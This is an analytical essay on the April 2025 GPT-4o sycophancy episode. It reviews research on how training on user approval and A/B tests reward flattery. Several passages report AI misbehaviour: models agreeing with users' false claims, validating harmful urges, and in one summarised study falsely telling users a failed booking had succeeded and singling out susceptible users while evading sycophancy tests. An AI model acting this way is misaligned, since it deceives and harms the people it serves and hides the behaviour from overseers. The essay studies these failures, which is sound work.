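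They then wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, since each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts under a similar preference model, and the bare corrections offered no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers, who could not look anything up, also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

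Optimising against this preference model had mixed effects. Picking the answer it scored highest, from up to 32, made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated their mistakes more often. Evidence from 2023 therefore already suggested that ratings could make a model more sycophantic on some measures.

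The study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by a team at Meta, distinguishes sycophancy from agreeing with a user who is right, which earlier work often failed to do. The team used a language model to grade how far each answer validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved it. On a sample of 299 answers, this grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time. The team then applied it to 41,783 examples from three datasets of human preferences and calculated how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

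| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's preference data | Crowd-workers, choosing as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open site for comparing models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a project on diverse values | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

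The overall preference for agreement is weak. In each collection the most common result was a tie, in which both answers were equally agreeable. Much of the preference also comes from cases where the user was right. These findings fit poorly with the simple explanation that people reward flattery. But according to the paper, if most users who make a claim are right, raters will have good reason to reward agreement, and a model may learn to agree whether or not the user is right.

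A weak preference can still have a large effect because training applies it repeatedly. In the worked example, a lead of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised flattery from 20% to 65%. The size of the effect in practice depends on how strongly training optimizes the model, and the Meta team did not train models on these three datasets to measure it.

Many developers now have a language model score answers against a written rubric instead of using human raters. Researchers chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make such a judge favour sycophancy, and asked a model to write a rubric for each. The request didn't mention flattery, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, small Llama models trained with such rubrics to show these values agreed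 inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, against 36.9% for models trained towards the opposite values. The gap had been 0.3 points after 10 steps and was still growing. The effect is modest given that the values were selected to produce one, and 20 values picked at random gave gaps in both directions. Still, replacing users' ratings with a written rubric may not prevent flattery if the rubric describes kindness carelessly.

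### Who gives the rating

The person who clicks thumbs-up in ChatGPT is usually the one who asked the question. A crowd-worker rating a stranger's conversation has less reason to be pleased when the chatbot takes the user's side in a quarrel.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that reward models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts. Part of the bias may come from raters who favour answers that match their own beliefs. If the rater also wrote the prompt, the prompt expresses the rater's belief, so the bias always favours agreement. A separate rater sometimes holds the opposite belief and rewards an answer that corrects the belief in the prompt.

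The Meta figures give it some support. On invalid moral and interpersonal claims, the closest match to situations where users want to hear that they behaved well, Chatbot Arena's users preferred agreement much more strongly than Anthropic's crowd-workers did. Over all claims, however, the crowd-workers had the slightly stronger preference. The datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so the difference cannot be attributed to the raters alone. A proper test would have two groups rate the same answers, with one group made up of the people who wrote the prompts.

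Users also judge an answer before they know how the advice turned out. A person told they were right to send an angry message may click thumbs-up at once and regret the message a week later, but the rating stays in the data. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, November 2024) lists this short-sightedness among the reasons that user feedback can reward harm. The study appeared five months before OpenAI's update and is the closest published experiment to training on thumbs data.

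In one study, researchers took a small, already safety-trained Llama model and let it talk to simulated users, who rated it thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, they trained the model on the ratings. In one setting, users described a harmful urge, such as wanting to use drugs again, and rated the model well if it supported them. In another, a flight booking failed without the user seeing the error. Within a few rounds, the model had learned to encourage the harmful urges and to tell users that the failed booking had gone through. On political questions, it came to agree strongly with even extreme views.

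Not everyone rewards such answers, so the researchers also mixed in users who preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and gave them harmful encouragement while behaving well with the rest. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed little or no increase. Adding safety examples to the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but removed little of the harmful behaviour. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes left subtler manipulation behind.

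Williams and colleagues' model could identify susceptible users more easily than it could in real life, because the simulated users' backgrounds hinted at who was gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Unlike that model, HH, the April version, flattered people so indiscriminately that they noticed within a day. A model that flattered only those who would welcome it might have received the same good ratings with far fewer complaints.

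### Memory

ChatGPT's memory feature carries information about a user from one conversation to the next, which can help the model predict what that user would like to hear. One of the changes combined in the April update involved memory. OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase.

Later evidence suggests the effect is fairly general. The Meta team gave 14 models a message from a fictional person, designed to invite sycophantic agreement, with or without a one-paragraph profile of that person before it. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The 14 models included GPT-4o, though presumably not the HH version.

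The controls make it unlikely that extra text alone was responsible. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. A long conversation that revealed a personality increased inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when the personality belonged to someone else. The matched profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question.

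These stress tests used synthetic people with complete, accurate profiles and messages written to fit them. A real user's saved memories may be only a few unrelated facts, such as owning a dog or following a diet, so OpenAI's statement could have been true of ChatGPT in April 2025. But the company had no sycophancy evaluation and may not have looked very hard.

Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings affects how readily the model flatters any user, while memory supplies details about a particular user when the model answers. The two could reinforce each other, because a model trained to please can use those details to tailor its flattery. Nobody has published an experiment that varies both.

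### Why the A/B test was no independent check

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users counted in both the training and the A/B test, so OpenAI was partly judging the update by the same measure it had used to train it.

An A/B test with real users could still catch some faults in a model trained for user approval. The training reward probably came from a prediction of what users would like, and such predictions can be wrong, so a model may learn odd phrasings that score highly without pleasing anyone. The test would expose that failure, along with slow answers, broken formatting and anything else that users dislike on sight. It could not expose a fault that users liked, and a larger test would only have increased confidence in the mistaken result.

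Choosing between candidate models by user approval also optimises for approval. It works like best-of-N selection, with whole models in place of single answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that OpenAI's engineers produce five candidates, that each has a 20% chance of being flattering, and that a flattering candidate always wins the test. The chance that they choose a flattering one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, even if thumbs data played no part in training. Using approval at both stages is worse than using it at only one, because training then makes flattering candidates more common and selection picks them out.

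Usage figures could have revealed a problem that thumbs-up ratings missed only if flattery failed to bring people back during the test. According to the employees, HH also did better on daily return. OpenAI had no offline evaluation for sycophancy, so the expert testers were the main source of evidence about HH's manner that did not depend on users' reactions.

### How well supported the diagnosis is

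There is good evidence that rewarding user approval can produce flattery, but it is much less certain that this explains the sycophancy of the April 2025 GPT-4o update. In its "early assessment", OpenAI wrote only that each change in the update "may have played a part" and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses, likely amplifying the shift".

GPT-4o flattered people before the April update, as Altman acknowledged at the time. The new thumbs signal may explain why the flattery got so much worse, but it cannot explain the earlier flattery.

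*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) suggests that supervised fine-tuning may be one source of sycophancy. The study ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models, using checkpoints their developers had released from each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, before any training on human preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have afterwards. Preference training increased the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Emotional validation rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning in all three models. The largest late increase, 11.7 points in one model's agreement with users' opinions, came in a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers and did not use human preferences.

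These results are a good reason to doubt that approval is the main origin of sycophancy in general, but they are weaker evidence about the April update. The three models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and learned from prepared pairs of answers, not from ongoing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by users. Measured by the models' internal activations, the preferred answers in those pairs leaned further towards sycophancy than the rejected ones. Approval may also have had an influence earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, because much of the material for that stage came from larger commercial models that had learned from human preferences. OpenAI was also explaining a difference between two versions of the same model, both of which had gone through supervised fine-tuning. But each of its updates involves new post-training, so new example answers could have contributed to that difference, and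 OpenAI has published nothing that would rule this out.

Itai Shapira, the first author of the theorems above, has since questioned how much factual sycophancy has to do with approval. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on multiple-choice questions paired with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models often adopted the wrong answer when the claim came from the user, and did so even more often when it came from an apparently credible source such as an expert. They deferred to the user about as much when told that only a private grader would see their answers and would mark them for accuracy. The researchers conclude that this kind of deference is largely a failure to weigh evidence, because the models give bare assertions too much weight.

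That explanation is reasonable for a model that accepts a wrong answer in a quiz. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that calls a plan for a novelty turd on a stick genius, because the user has given no evidence that the plan is good. The private-grader result also does not rule out approval as a cause, because a model rewarded for agreeing throughout its training may keep agreeing out of habit even when there is no user to please.

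OpenAI could settle much of this with ablations, which repeat the training with one ingredient left out. If OpenAI retrained the April update without the thumbs signal and the flattery disappeared, the diagnosis would be right in its main point. If the flattery persisted, the cause would be the other changes or the example answers. Restoring the thumbs signal and giving the primary reward signal more weight would test whether balance was the problem. OpenAI has not published any such experiment or the weights of the signals, and it has not released a later version of its early assessment.

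## Three readings of the rollback

OpenAI's diagnosis, even if correct, does not explain why the company withdrew a model that users had preferred in testing, or whether it would do so again. The reputation reading is that OpenAI accepted a loss of engagement to protect its name. The incentive reading is that it removed one release but kept the commercial pressures and training methods that had produced it. The no-conflict reading is that flattery eventually drives users away, so OpenAI lost nothing it should have wanted to keep when it withdrew the model. Few commentators in 2025 held any of these views in full, and several made narrower points that support only part of one.

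### Reputation ahead of engagement

The reputation reading is largely a reconstruction. The closest statement of it is second-hand. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, an issue of his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert (2025) wrote that a surprising number of respected people he knew in AI thought the change was intentional and "only rolled back because of a negative reaction". He didn't name them, and he disagreed. Their view is also more cynical than the reputation reading requires, since OpenAI could have put its reputation ahead of engagement even if the flattery was an accident. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call the episode "an embarrassing reputational stumble", but that describes its effect on OpenAI rather than the reason for the rollback.

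The order of events supports this reading. Before the launch, OpenAI let users' preference for HH outweigh its own testers' doubts. By Sunday it had decided to withdraw HH. The public reaction had changed by then, but nothing published suggests that the test result had. OpenAI then admitted its mistake in detail and promised to block future launches over bad behaviour even when an A/B test looked good. A company that cared only about usage could have toned HH down with a new system prompt, kept it in service and said very little.

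But OpenAI was also monitoring usage that weekend, so it had more information than public opinion alone. The screenshots that embarrassed the company were also evidence that ChatGPT might be endorsing delusions. Managers would have had reason to pull the model whether they were worried about users or headlines, and an outsider couldn't tell from the decision which concern motivated it.

A little arithmetic shows how much a three-day reversal can reveal about motive. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two explanations according to how likely each makes it:

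new odds = old odds × P(reversal | explanation A) / P(reversal | explanation B)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company protecting its reputation would withdraw such a model within three days 90% of the time, and a company afraid of losing users later would do so 80% of the time. Someone who started with even odds between the two would move to 1.125 to 1, or about 53%, in favor of reputation, so the rollback barely helps distinguish them. It is much stronger evidence against the idea that OpenAI would keep any model that raised usage, whatever else the model did. If such a company would withdraw the model only 10% of the time, even odds between that idea and the reputation reading would become 9 to 1 in favor of reputation.

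How much OpenAI gave up also matters, but nobody outside the company knows. It lost only whatever advantage HH had over GG, the March version, which Altman also considered too flattering. Withdrawing GG as well would have been a bigger sacrifice and therefore more revealing.

The promise to block launches is similar, because it won't constrain OpenAI until the company has another popular candidate that its testers dislike. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about the AI industry, at first complained that he saw no specific commitment not to make the same wrong call again. He then acknowledged that the new rule gave testers a form of veto, but he wanted OpenAI to go further and hold back any model that the testers agree feels wrong until someone convinces them otherwise.

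### Incentives left in place

Goedecke argued for the incentive reading in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, published a day before OpenAI's first account. Dark patterns are interfaces designed to trick people into doing things they don't want to do, such as subscriptions that are easy to start but need a phone call to cancel. Goedecke, who works at a company that builds AI tools, classed flattery as a dark pattern because it leads people to spend more time talking to the model. He wrote that even if OpenAI toned GPT-4o down, the incentives for AI companies to make sycophantic models "are not going away". Companies train their models on approval and compete on leaderboards such as LM Arena.

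He also quoted an anecdote from Mikhail Parakhin, the former Microsoft executive. When Parakhin's team was first shipping a memory feature, it planned to let users see the model's profiles of them. People were so offended by entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies" that the team hid the profiles, and Parakhin gave this as the reason for "this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF". Parakhin did not explain in his post how he knew what OpenAI had done in training GPT-4o. But if he is right that people are this sensitive, rolling back an update does not remove companies' reason to flatter them.

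Former OpenAI insiders focused on the thumbs data. Emmett Shear, briefly its chief executive, called the way OpenAI trained on user feedback misguided and predicted that it would "inevitably lead to further issues like this one". He argued that reinforcement learning finds shortcuts to whatever it rewards. A model rewarded for solving maths problems may find ways to get technically correct answers that do not hold up, which Shear thought tolerable, but when the reward comes from users, the shortcut is to manipulate them. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, was more guarded. He was glad that OpenAI had shared the information, but thought that including thumbs-up data at all was "risky", because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

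Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI had nowhere renounced using thumbs ratings to reward models. He wanted it to use them only for assessment. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) quotes his broader conclusion that OpenAI is "optimizing for engagement" and on a path to "increasingly misaligned models", meaning models whose aims differ from those their makers intended.

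Lowe, Mowshowitz and Goedecke all understood OpenAI's 2 May account to mean that the company had not used thumbs data as a reward before HH. If so, the rollback to GG gave people a model trained without that reward, at least for a while. Goedecke's original explanation, that clicks on the thumbs buttons had shaped the models from the start, would also be partly wrong, as he acknowledged in a later note. But in its 29 April account, OpenAI described thumbs feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models. Both statements could be true if OpenAI used the ratings in some other way for earlier versions, for instance to choose example answers. OpenAI has not explained the difference.

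Removing the thumbs signal would still leave selection by A/B test. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an essay from late 2025, compares this selection to evolution. Models drift towards whatever keeps users coming back, regardless of what the engineers intended. Some of that will be real usefulness, but the rest might include ending every answer with an unnecessary follow-up question, hiding ignorance so that the user doesn't try a competitor, or encouraging emotional attachment.

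The essay concedes that this pressure is weak, because a decision to release or reject an update carries at most one bit of information, and says such tests had probably done little to shape models so far. Choosing one of five candidates carries about 2.3 bits (log₂5). That is far too little to build a skilled manipulator from nothing, but enough to pick out a flatterer that training has already produced, which is roughly what happened with HH.

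Lambert thought people were attributing to malice what was a "simple training (and evaluation, so, tooling) error". He said OpenAI's culture favoured useful output over "engagement farming", even at some cost to its business. He also reported that people in charge of behaviour training at several AI companies had told him that raising user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". Nobody else can check these private conversations, but the claim is plausible. It only slightly weakens the incentive reading, because retention can still influence which model is released if the people choosing between candidates look at how often users return.

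Goedecke made a similar point about intent, arguing that a broken "unsubscribe" button traps the customer whether or not anyone meant it to. He still believed that the sycophancy was "largely deliberate", though he had no inside evidence. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, denied this in a Reddit question-and-answer session, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

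Some critics who seem to support the incentive reading were making different arguments. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, was alarmed around 2020 by the way emotionally vulnerable people used Replika, a companion app built on the company's language model. When she asked the model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that "training chatbots to engage with people and keep them coming back presented risks", and that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". This is good evidence that people at OpenAI knew about the danger years before HH. But in these remarks she was discussing training for engagement in general, not what OpenAI changed after the rollback.

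Georgetown Law writes that AI companies have an incentive to make products users enjoy, and that agreeable chatbots are one way to do it. But most of its evidence about OpenAI concerns cuts to safety work. In May 2024 the company dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on AI safety, and one of the team's departing leaders wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In early 2025 OpenAI launched two products before publishing their safety reports. On 15 April, less than two weeks before HH, it removed "mass manipulation" from the risks that its main safety framework covers before deployment. This record points more clearly to haste and a narrower idea of safety than to a pursuit of daily users.

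Steven Adler and Sanmi Koyejo expected sycophancy to persist for technical reasons. Adler, the former safety researcher, told Goldman that it is "extremely hard to align a model to the precise values you want". Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, said that fully addressing sycophancy would take more substantial changes in how companies develop and train models. If they are right, even a company with no growth targets could produce a flattering chatbot by accident, so continued sycophancy in later models would not prove that commercial incentives were to blame.

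The incentive reading is impossible to refute if it means only that OpenAI's incentives survived the rollback. A rollback replaces one model with another, and OpenAI will want users to return for as long as it sells a chatbot. The reading is worth testing only if it means that these incentives went on to decide how OpenAI trained its models and which ones it released. A launch rule that actually stopped popular but sycophantic models would count against that version, even if OpenAI wanted growth as much as before.

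### No real conflict

OpenAI's own explanation comes closest to the no-conflict reading. On 29 April OpenAI wrote that it had failed to account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time", and that it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This implies that flattery pleases people at first but disappoints them later, so a company that measured satisfaction for long enough would have no reason to want it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* quotes a later company post: "We're not trying to maximize the time you spend with ChatGPT." In that post, OpenAI prioritized satisfaction, completed tasks and overall usefulness instead. The claim that OpenAI's interests and its users' could never diverge is an inference from these statements, not something OpenAI said in them.

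This reading has some merit. Praise is informative only if bad work is less likely to receive it than good work. If a chatbot calls every outline a game-changer, users learn nothing about their outlines, and they may notice, as Goldman did. Businesses have more to lose. VentureBeat warned that a flattering chatbot could endorse employees' poor decisions, and suggested that companies might move to models they could host and control themselves. Lambert noted that longer conversations also raise OpenAI's costs, but added that heavy use is ChatGPT's biggest advantage and that OpenAI has to protect it.

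Whether flattery pays depends on how fast its appeal wears off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering model raises usage by 2 percentage points in its first month, and that this gain shrinks by d points every month after that, eventually becoming a loss. Adding up the monthly differences over T months gives

total = 2T − d · T(T − 1)/2

If d is 0.5, the total after a year is 24 − 33 = −9, and flattery has reduced usage. If d is 0.2, the total is 24 − 13.2 = +10.8, and flattery has increased it. A one-month A/B test would show the same 2-point gain in both cases, so HH's success in the test is compatible with either outcome. The test also cannot establish that flattery produced the gain, because HH combined several changes. Lambert wondered whether HH might have been a much better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

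The speed of the rollback doesn't help distinguish the readings either. Within three days of a launch, OpenAI could not have measured HH's effect on usage over several months. If the company acted out of concern for long-term satisfaction, it relied on a forecast based on complaints.

Two critics argued that the complaints did not justify such a forecast. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that people were talking about GPT-4o only because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". He expected AI to be capable of subtler flattery soon. Goedecke also thought the model's flattery was too strong for engineers who already knew how chatbots behave. He considered it plausible that the average user loved the validation, and noted that only OpenAI had the data. Jang said that some users had liked the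 model's outgoing, emoji-filled style, especially for brainstorming and design, while others found it off-putting.

This is a serious problem for the no-conflict reading. In the formula, a subtler model could keep the 2-point gain while reducing d, and self-interest would then favour more skilful flattery. Evidence that crude flattery repels users does not show that all flattery does. OpenAI's plan to let users choose between personalities would not solve this problem, because some users may choose the one that flatters them.

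Long-term satisfaction is also a poor measure of a person's interests. If ChatGPT wrongly encourages someone to leave a partner, that person may be satisfied with the advice for years. Goedecke described a worse possibility, in which a user publishes an essay that the chatbot has called groundbreaking, sees it ignored, and goes back to the chatbot for comfort. The bad advice brings the user back, which would count as a success in a longer test. Averages would also hide severe harm to a small group, since average satisfaction could rise even if flattery were disastrous for one user in a thousand and mildly pleasant for the others.

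OpenAI promised to block models that behave badly even if they score well in A/B tests. It would hardly need that rule if the tests always agreed with its judgement of good behaviour, so the promise is hard to reconcile with the idea that there was never a conflict. OpenAI could answer that the conflict is only with short-term metrics and that better ones would remove it. That answer depends on a long-term measure that detects subtle flattery, and in May 2025 OpenAI could say only that it was working to improve its tests.

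### Four questions in dispute

Some of these explanations are compatible. Public embarrassment could have led OpenAI to remove a conspicuous model while leaving its training methods and growth targets unchanged. And if a bad reputation drives users away from a chatbot, protecting that reputation also protects engagement, which brings the reputation reading close to the no-conflict one. The incentive and no-conflict readings are incompatible, because flattery is profitable only under the first.

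Three days in April cannot settle this, but four questions of fact can narrow it down.

| Question | If reputation outweighed engagement | If the incentives stayed in charge | If there was no real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do flattering answers bring users back? | Yes, so withdrawing HH had a price | Yes, at least when the flattery is subtle | Perhaps briefly, but not in the long run |
| Did OpenAI stop training on user approval? | Not necessarily, but concerns about behaviour should sometimes override it | No, or only in name | It should have moved to longer-term measures |
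| Do later ChatGPT models flatter less? | Yes, above all where the public would notice | Obvious flattery falls, while subtler kinds persist or return | Yes, including the subtler kinds |
| Did embarrassment, harm or lawsuits drive the later corrections? | Mainly embarrassment, so corrections follow bad publicity | Outside pressure of some kind, including lawsuits | OpenAI's own evidence of harm or dissatisfaction, often before any scandal |

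## Whether flattering answers bring users back

OpenAI may have given up some usage by withdrawing HH if flattery brings people back. HH did better in the company's own test, but OpenAI has published no figures, so most of the public evidence comes from experiments with other chatbots.

Many of these experiments, and much of the public argument, may conflate sycophancy with warmth, which is a matter of tone. A chatbot can kindly tell someone that they owe their sister an apology without being sycophantic. Replying "Your decision was correct" to a person who behaved badly is sycophantic, even without any warmth. If people return for the warmth, OpenAI could keep these users without flattering them.

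### What a test of a few days can measure

Because chance decides who gets the new version in an A/B test, a difference in ratings or return visits that is too large to be luck must come from that version, even after a few days. ChatGPT's huge audience also makes such tests very precise. A rule of thumb for comparing two return rates is

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / δ²

where n is the number of users needed in each group, p is the share who return, and δ is the smallest difference the company wants a good chance of detecting. If half of users return, 40,000 people in each group are enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. That is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

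But even a precise result can mislead. People may try out a new personality because it is new, or dislike it because it is unfamiliar, and both reactions can fade. Trust may take longer to change, since people often learn that advice was bad only after the test has ended. OpenAI would have to keep some users on the old version for months and keep comparing the groups to detect these changes.

A small test also doesn't capture the effect of publicity. Users in the HH trial saw only the compliments they received themselves. After the launch, people compared screenshots and saw that ChatGPT would also praise a plan to sell excrement on a stick, which made its praise less meaningful. HH could therefore have increased return visits in the test but reduced them after the full release.

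An average can also hide effects on small groups. If a new version drove away one user in a thousand who would otherwise have returned, the return rate would fall by 0.1 percentage points. By the same rule of thumb, OpenAI would need 4 million people in each group to detect the loss. The test counts every user equally, however much they complain. This is useful when a vocal minority dislikes emojis, but it makes the test a poor way to decide about a minority whose delusions the chatbot is encouraging.

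### Willingness to return after one conversation

The most widely cited experiments on this question come from Stanford. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. They added a third experiment in the version published in *Science* under the same title (2026), bringing the total to 2,405.

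In the most realistic of the three, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to treat them as the opposite. People who talked to the approving version rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 0.61 points (13%) higher on a seven-point scale. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. They were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on the scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends.

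The other two experiments used written scenarios. Participants imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's actions. Approval again raised willingness to return, by 0.83 points in one experiment and 0.96 in the other.

One of these experiments, with 804 people, also tested warmth by giving half the replies a friendly, human-like style and half a neutral, machine-like one. In the *Science* version, Cheng and colleagues report that style had no significant effect on willingness to return once they corrected for testing several outcomes. In the preprint, they had reported a borderline interaction between style and approval on that measure. So in these scenarios, people seemed to want to return because the reply took their side, and its friendliness seemed to matter little.

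Cheng and colleagues write that sycophancy "drives engagement", but their experiments recorded only what participants said they would do, not whether they did it. People who have just felt understood may say they will return and then forget. The comparison was also extreme, because the other chatbot disapproved of the participants. People may prefer flattery to disapproval but would perhaps prefer a fair answer to either. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as tacit approval.

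### Three weeks of affirmation

Later experiments fill part of that gap. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a chatbot that affirmed users' views with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides, and in some studies with one that challenged the user. All versions ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions on tone, so the comparison comes closer to separating the effect of affirmation from that of warmth. However, the researchers had a second model remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies, which may have removed some of the warmth too.

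In the longest study, 1,364 American adults either used one of the three chatbots for 12 sessions over three weeks or joined a control group that used none. Chatbot users discussed personal matters, often questionable choices such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the affirming chatbot felt more understood from the start than people with the neutral one, and this feeling grew faster, although neither chatbot remembered earlier sessions. They also found their conversations more helpful throughout. The gap between their inclination to seek advice from friends and family and their inclination to ask the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than in the neutral group.

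These results are some evidence against the idea that people soon tire of flattery. The earlier arithmetic assumed that a flattering model's advantage shrinks by d points a month. The results give no sign that d is large in the first three weeks, at least for personal advice, but they can't show what happens after six months.

The trial did not measure voluntary return either. The researchers paid participants and gave them a $10 bonus for completing all sessions. About 16% of people in the chatbot groups dropped out, with no significant difference between the groups. Strong dislike of the neutral or challenging version might have led more of its users to drop out, but the payment gave everyone a reason to stay.

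Over the three weeks, the affirmed group was also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small, but satisfaction ratings for the chatbot would not capture it, since the affirmed group was more satisfied with the chatbot than the neutral group was.

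In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and choose one to continue with. Just over half (54.6%) chose the affirming version, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best. They were more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say their choice was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. This supports the worry about letting users choose a personality, though each conversation lasted only three turns.

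### When more flattery stops working

The best evidence against the idea that people simply want flattery comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,510 Americans each did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings or choosing how much to save. Participants first said which way they were leaning. In most of the tasks, they then chatted for up to four minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one told to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

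The ordinary chatbot was already somewhat sycophantic. It was more flattering than critical in every task, and about 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. That share rose to 77% in the more sycophantic version, which participants rated as less useful and less enjoyable.

Participants also chose whether a future conversation should use the same chatbot or a different one, knowing that the choice would count for a random 1% of them. The more sycophantic version again did slightly worse, but this result was weaker and significant only at the 10% level. Because the choice could have consequences, it is somewhat better evidence than a promise to return. But participants were choosing between chatbots within a paid experiment, which is little evidence of whether people would return to ChatGPT in everyday life.

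These findings need not contradict the others. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models, and suggest that existing models may already be close to the amount of validation that users like best. A curve with a single peak would fit all the results. Let s be the strength of affirmation on a scale from 0 to 10, and let a chatbot's appeal be

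appeal = 12s − s²

which peaks at s = 6. The numbers are only for illustration. A disapproving chatbot at s = 2 scores 20, a neutral one at 4 scores 32, a mildly flattering one at 6 scores 36, and a very flattering one at 9 scores 27. Cheng's participants would prefer approval to disapproval and Ibrahim's would prefer it to neutrality, while Conlon and Schwardmann's would find the extra flattery too much.

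HH would beat GG on such a curve only if HH were closer to the peak or better in some other way, and OpenAI's test cannot show which. The peak probably also depends on the task. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may want an ally, but praise is of little use to a person who will earn a bonus for forecasting earnings correctly.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of everyday tasks, gives a similar picture of users' opinions but finds little effect on how much they chat. Users rated an objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic version, and an ordinary baseline version did about as well as the sycophantic ones. Conversations averaged 3.57 exchanges with the objective chatbot and 3.28 with the most sycophantic one, so the higher rating did not come with longer conversations. OpenAI's incentives depend on both how much users like a chatbot's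 manner and how much they use it.

### Users who do not notice

The no-conflict reading depends on users eventually finding out that flattery has left them worse off. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether novices would notice while using a sycophantic chatbot for a practical task. The researchers asked 24 students to repair two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors such as badly unbalanced data. Every student used one chatbot that went along with their mistaken ideas about what was wrong and another that corrected those ideas. The researchers designed the two chatbots to behave alike when the student had made no mistake.

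With the agreeable chatbot, the students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, spent more time on unhelpful suggestions and ended with significantly worse programs. Yet they rated the two chatbots equally for qualities such as helpfulness and reliability, and 71% said they noticed no difference. The chatbots differed in how much they agreed with the students but not in compliments or friendliness, so the study is also a fairly clean test of sycophancy alone.

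The agreeable chatbot got no higher ratings, which gives a company like OpenAI no reason to prefer it. But its ratings were also no lower, even though it left people with worse work, so a company that relied on user complaints might not learn of the problem for a long time. With only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in ratings. The students also lacked the expert knowledge needed to see what had gone wrong.

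Stanford (2026) quotes Dan Jurafsky, senior author on the Stanford experiments, as saying that users "are aware that models behave in sycophantic and flattering ways". This is compatible with the students' failure to notice, because people can know that chatbots flatter in general and still take a particular reply as sincere. Participants in the experiments often called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair".

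### Heavy use and worse outcomes

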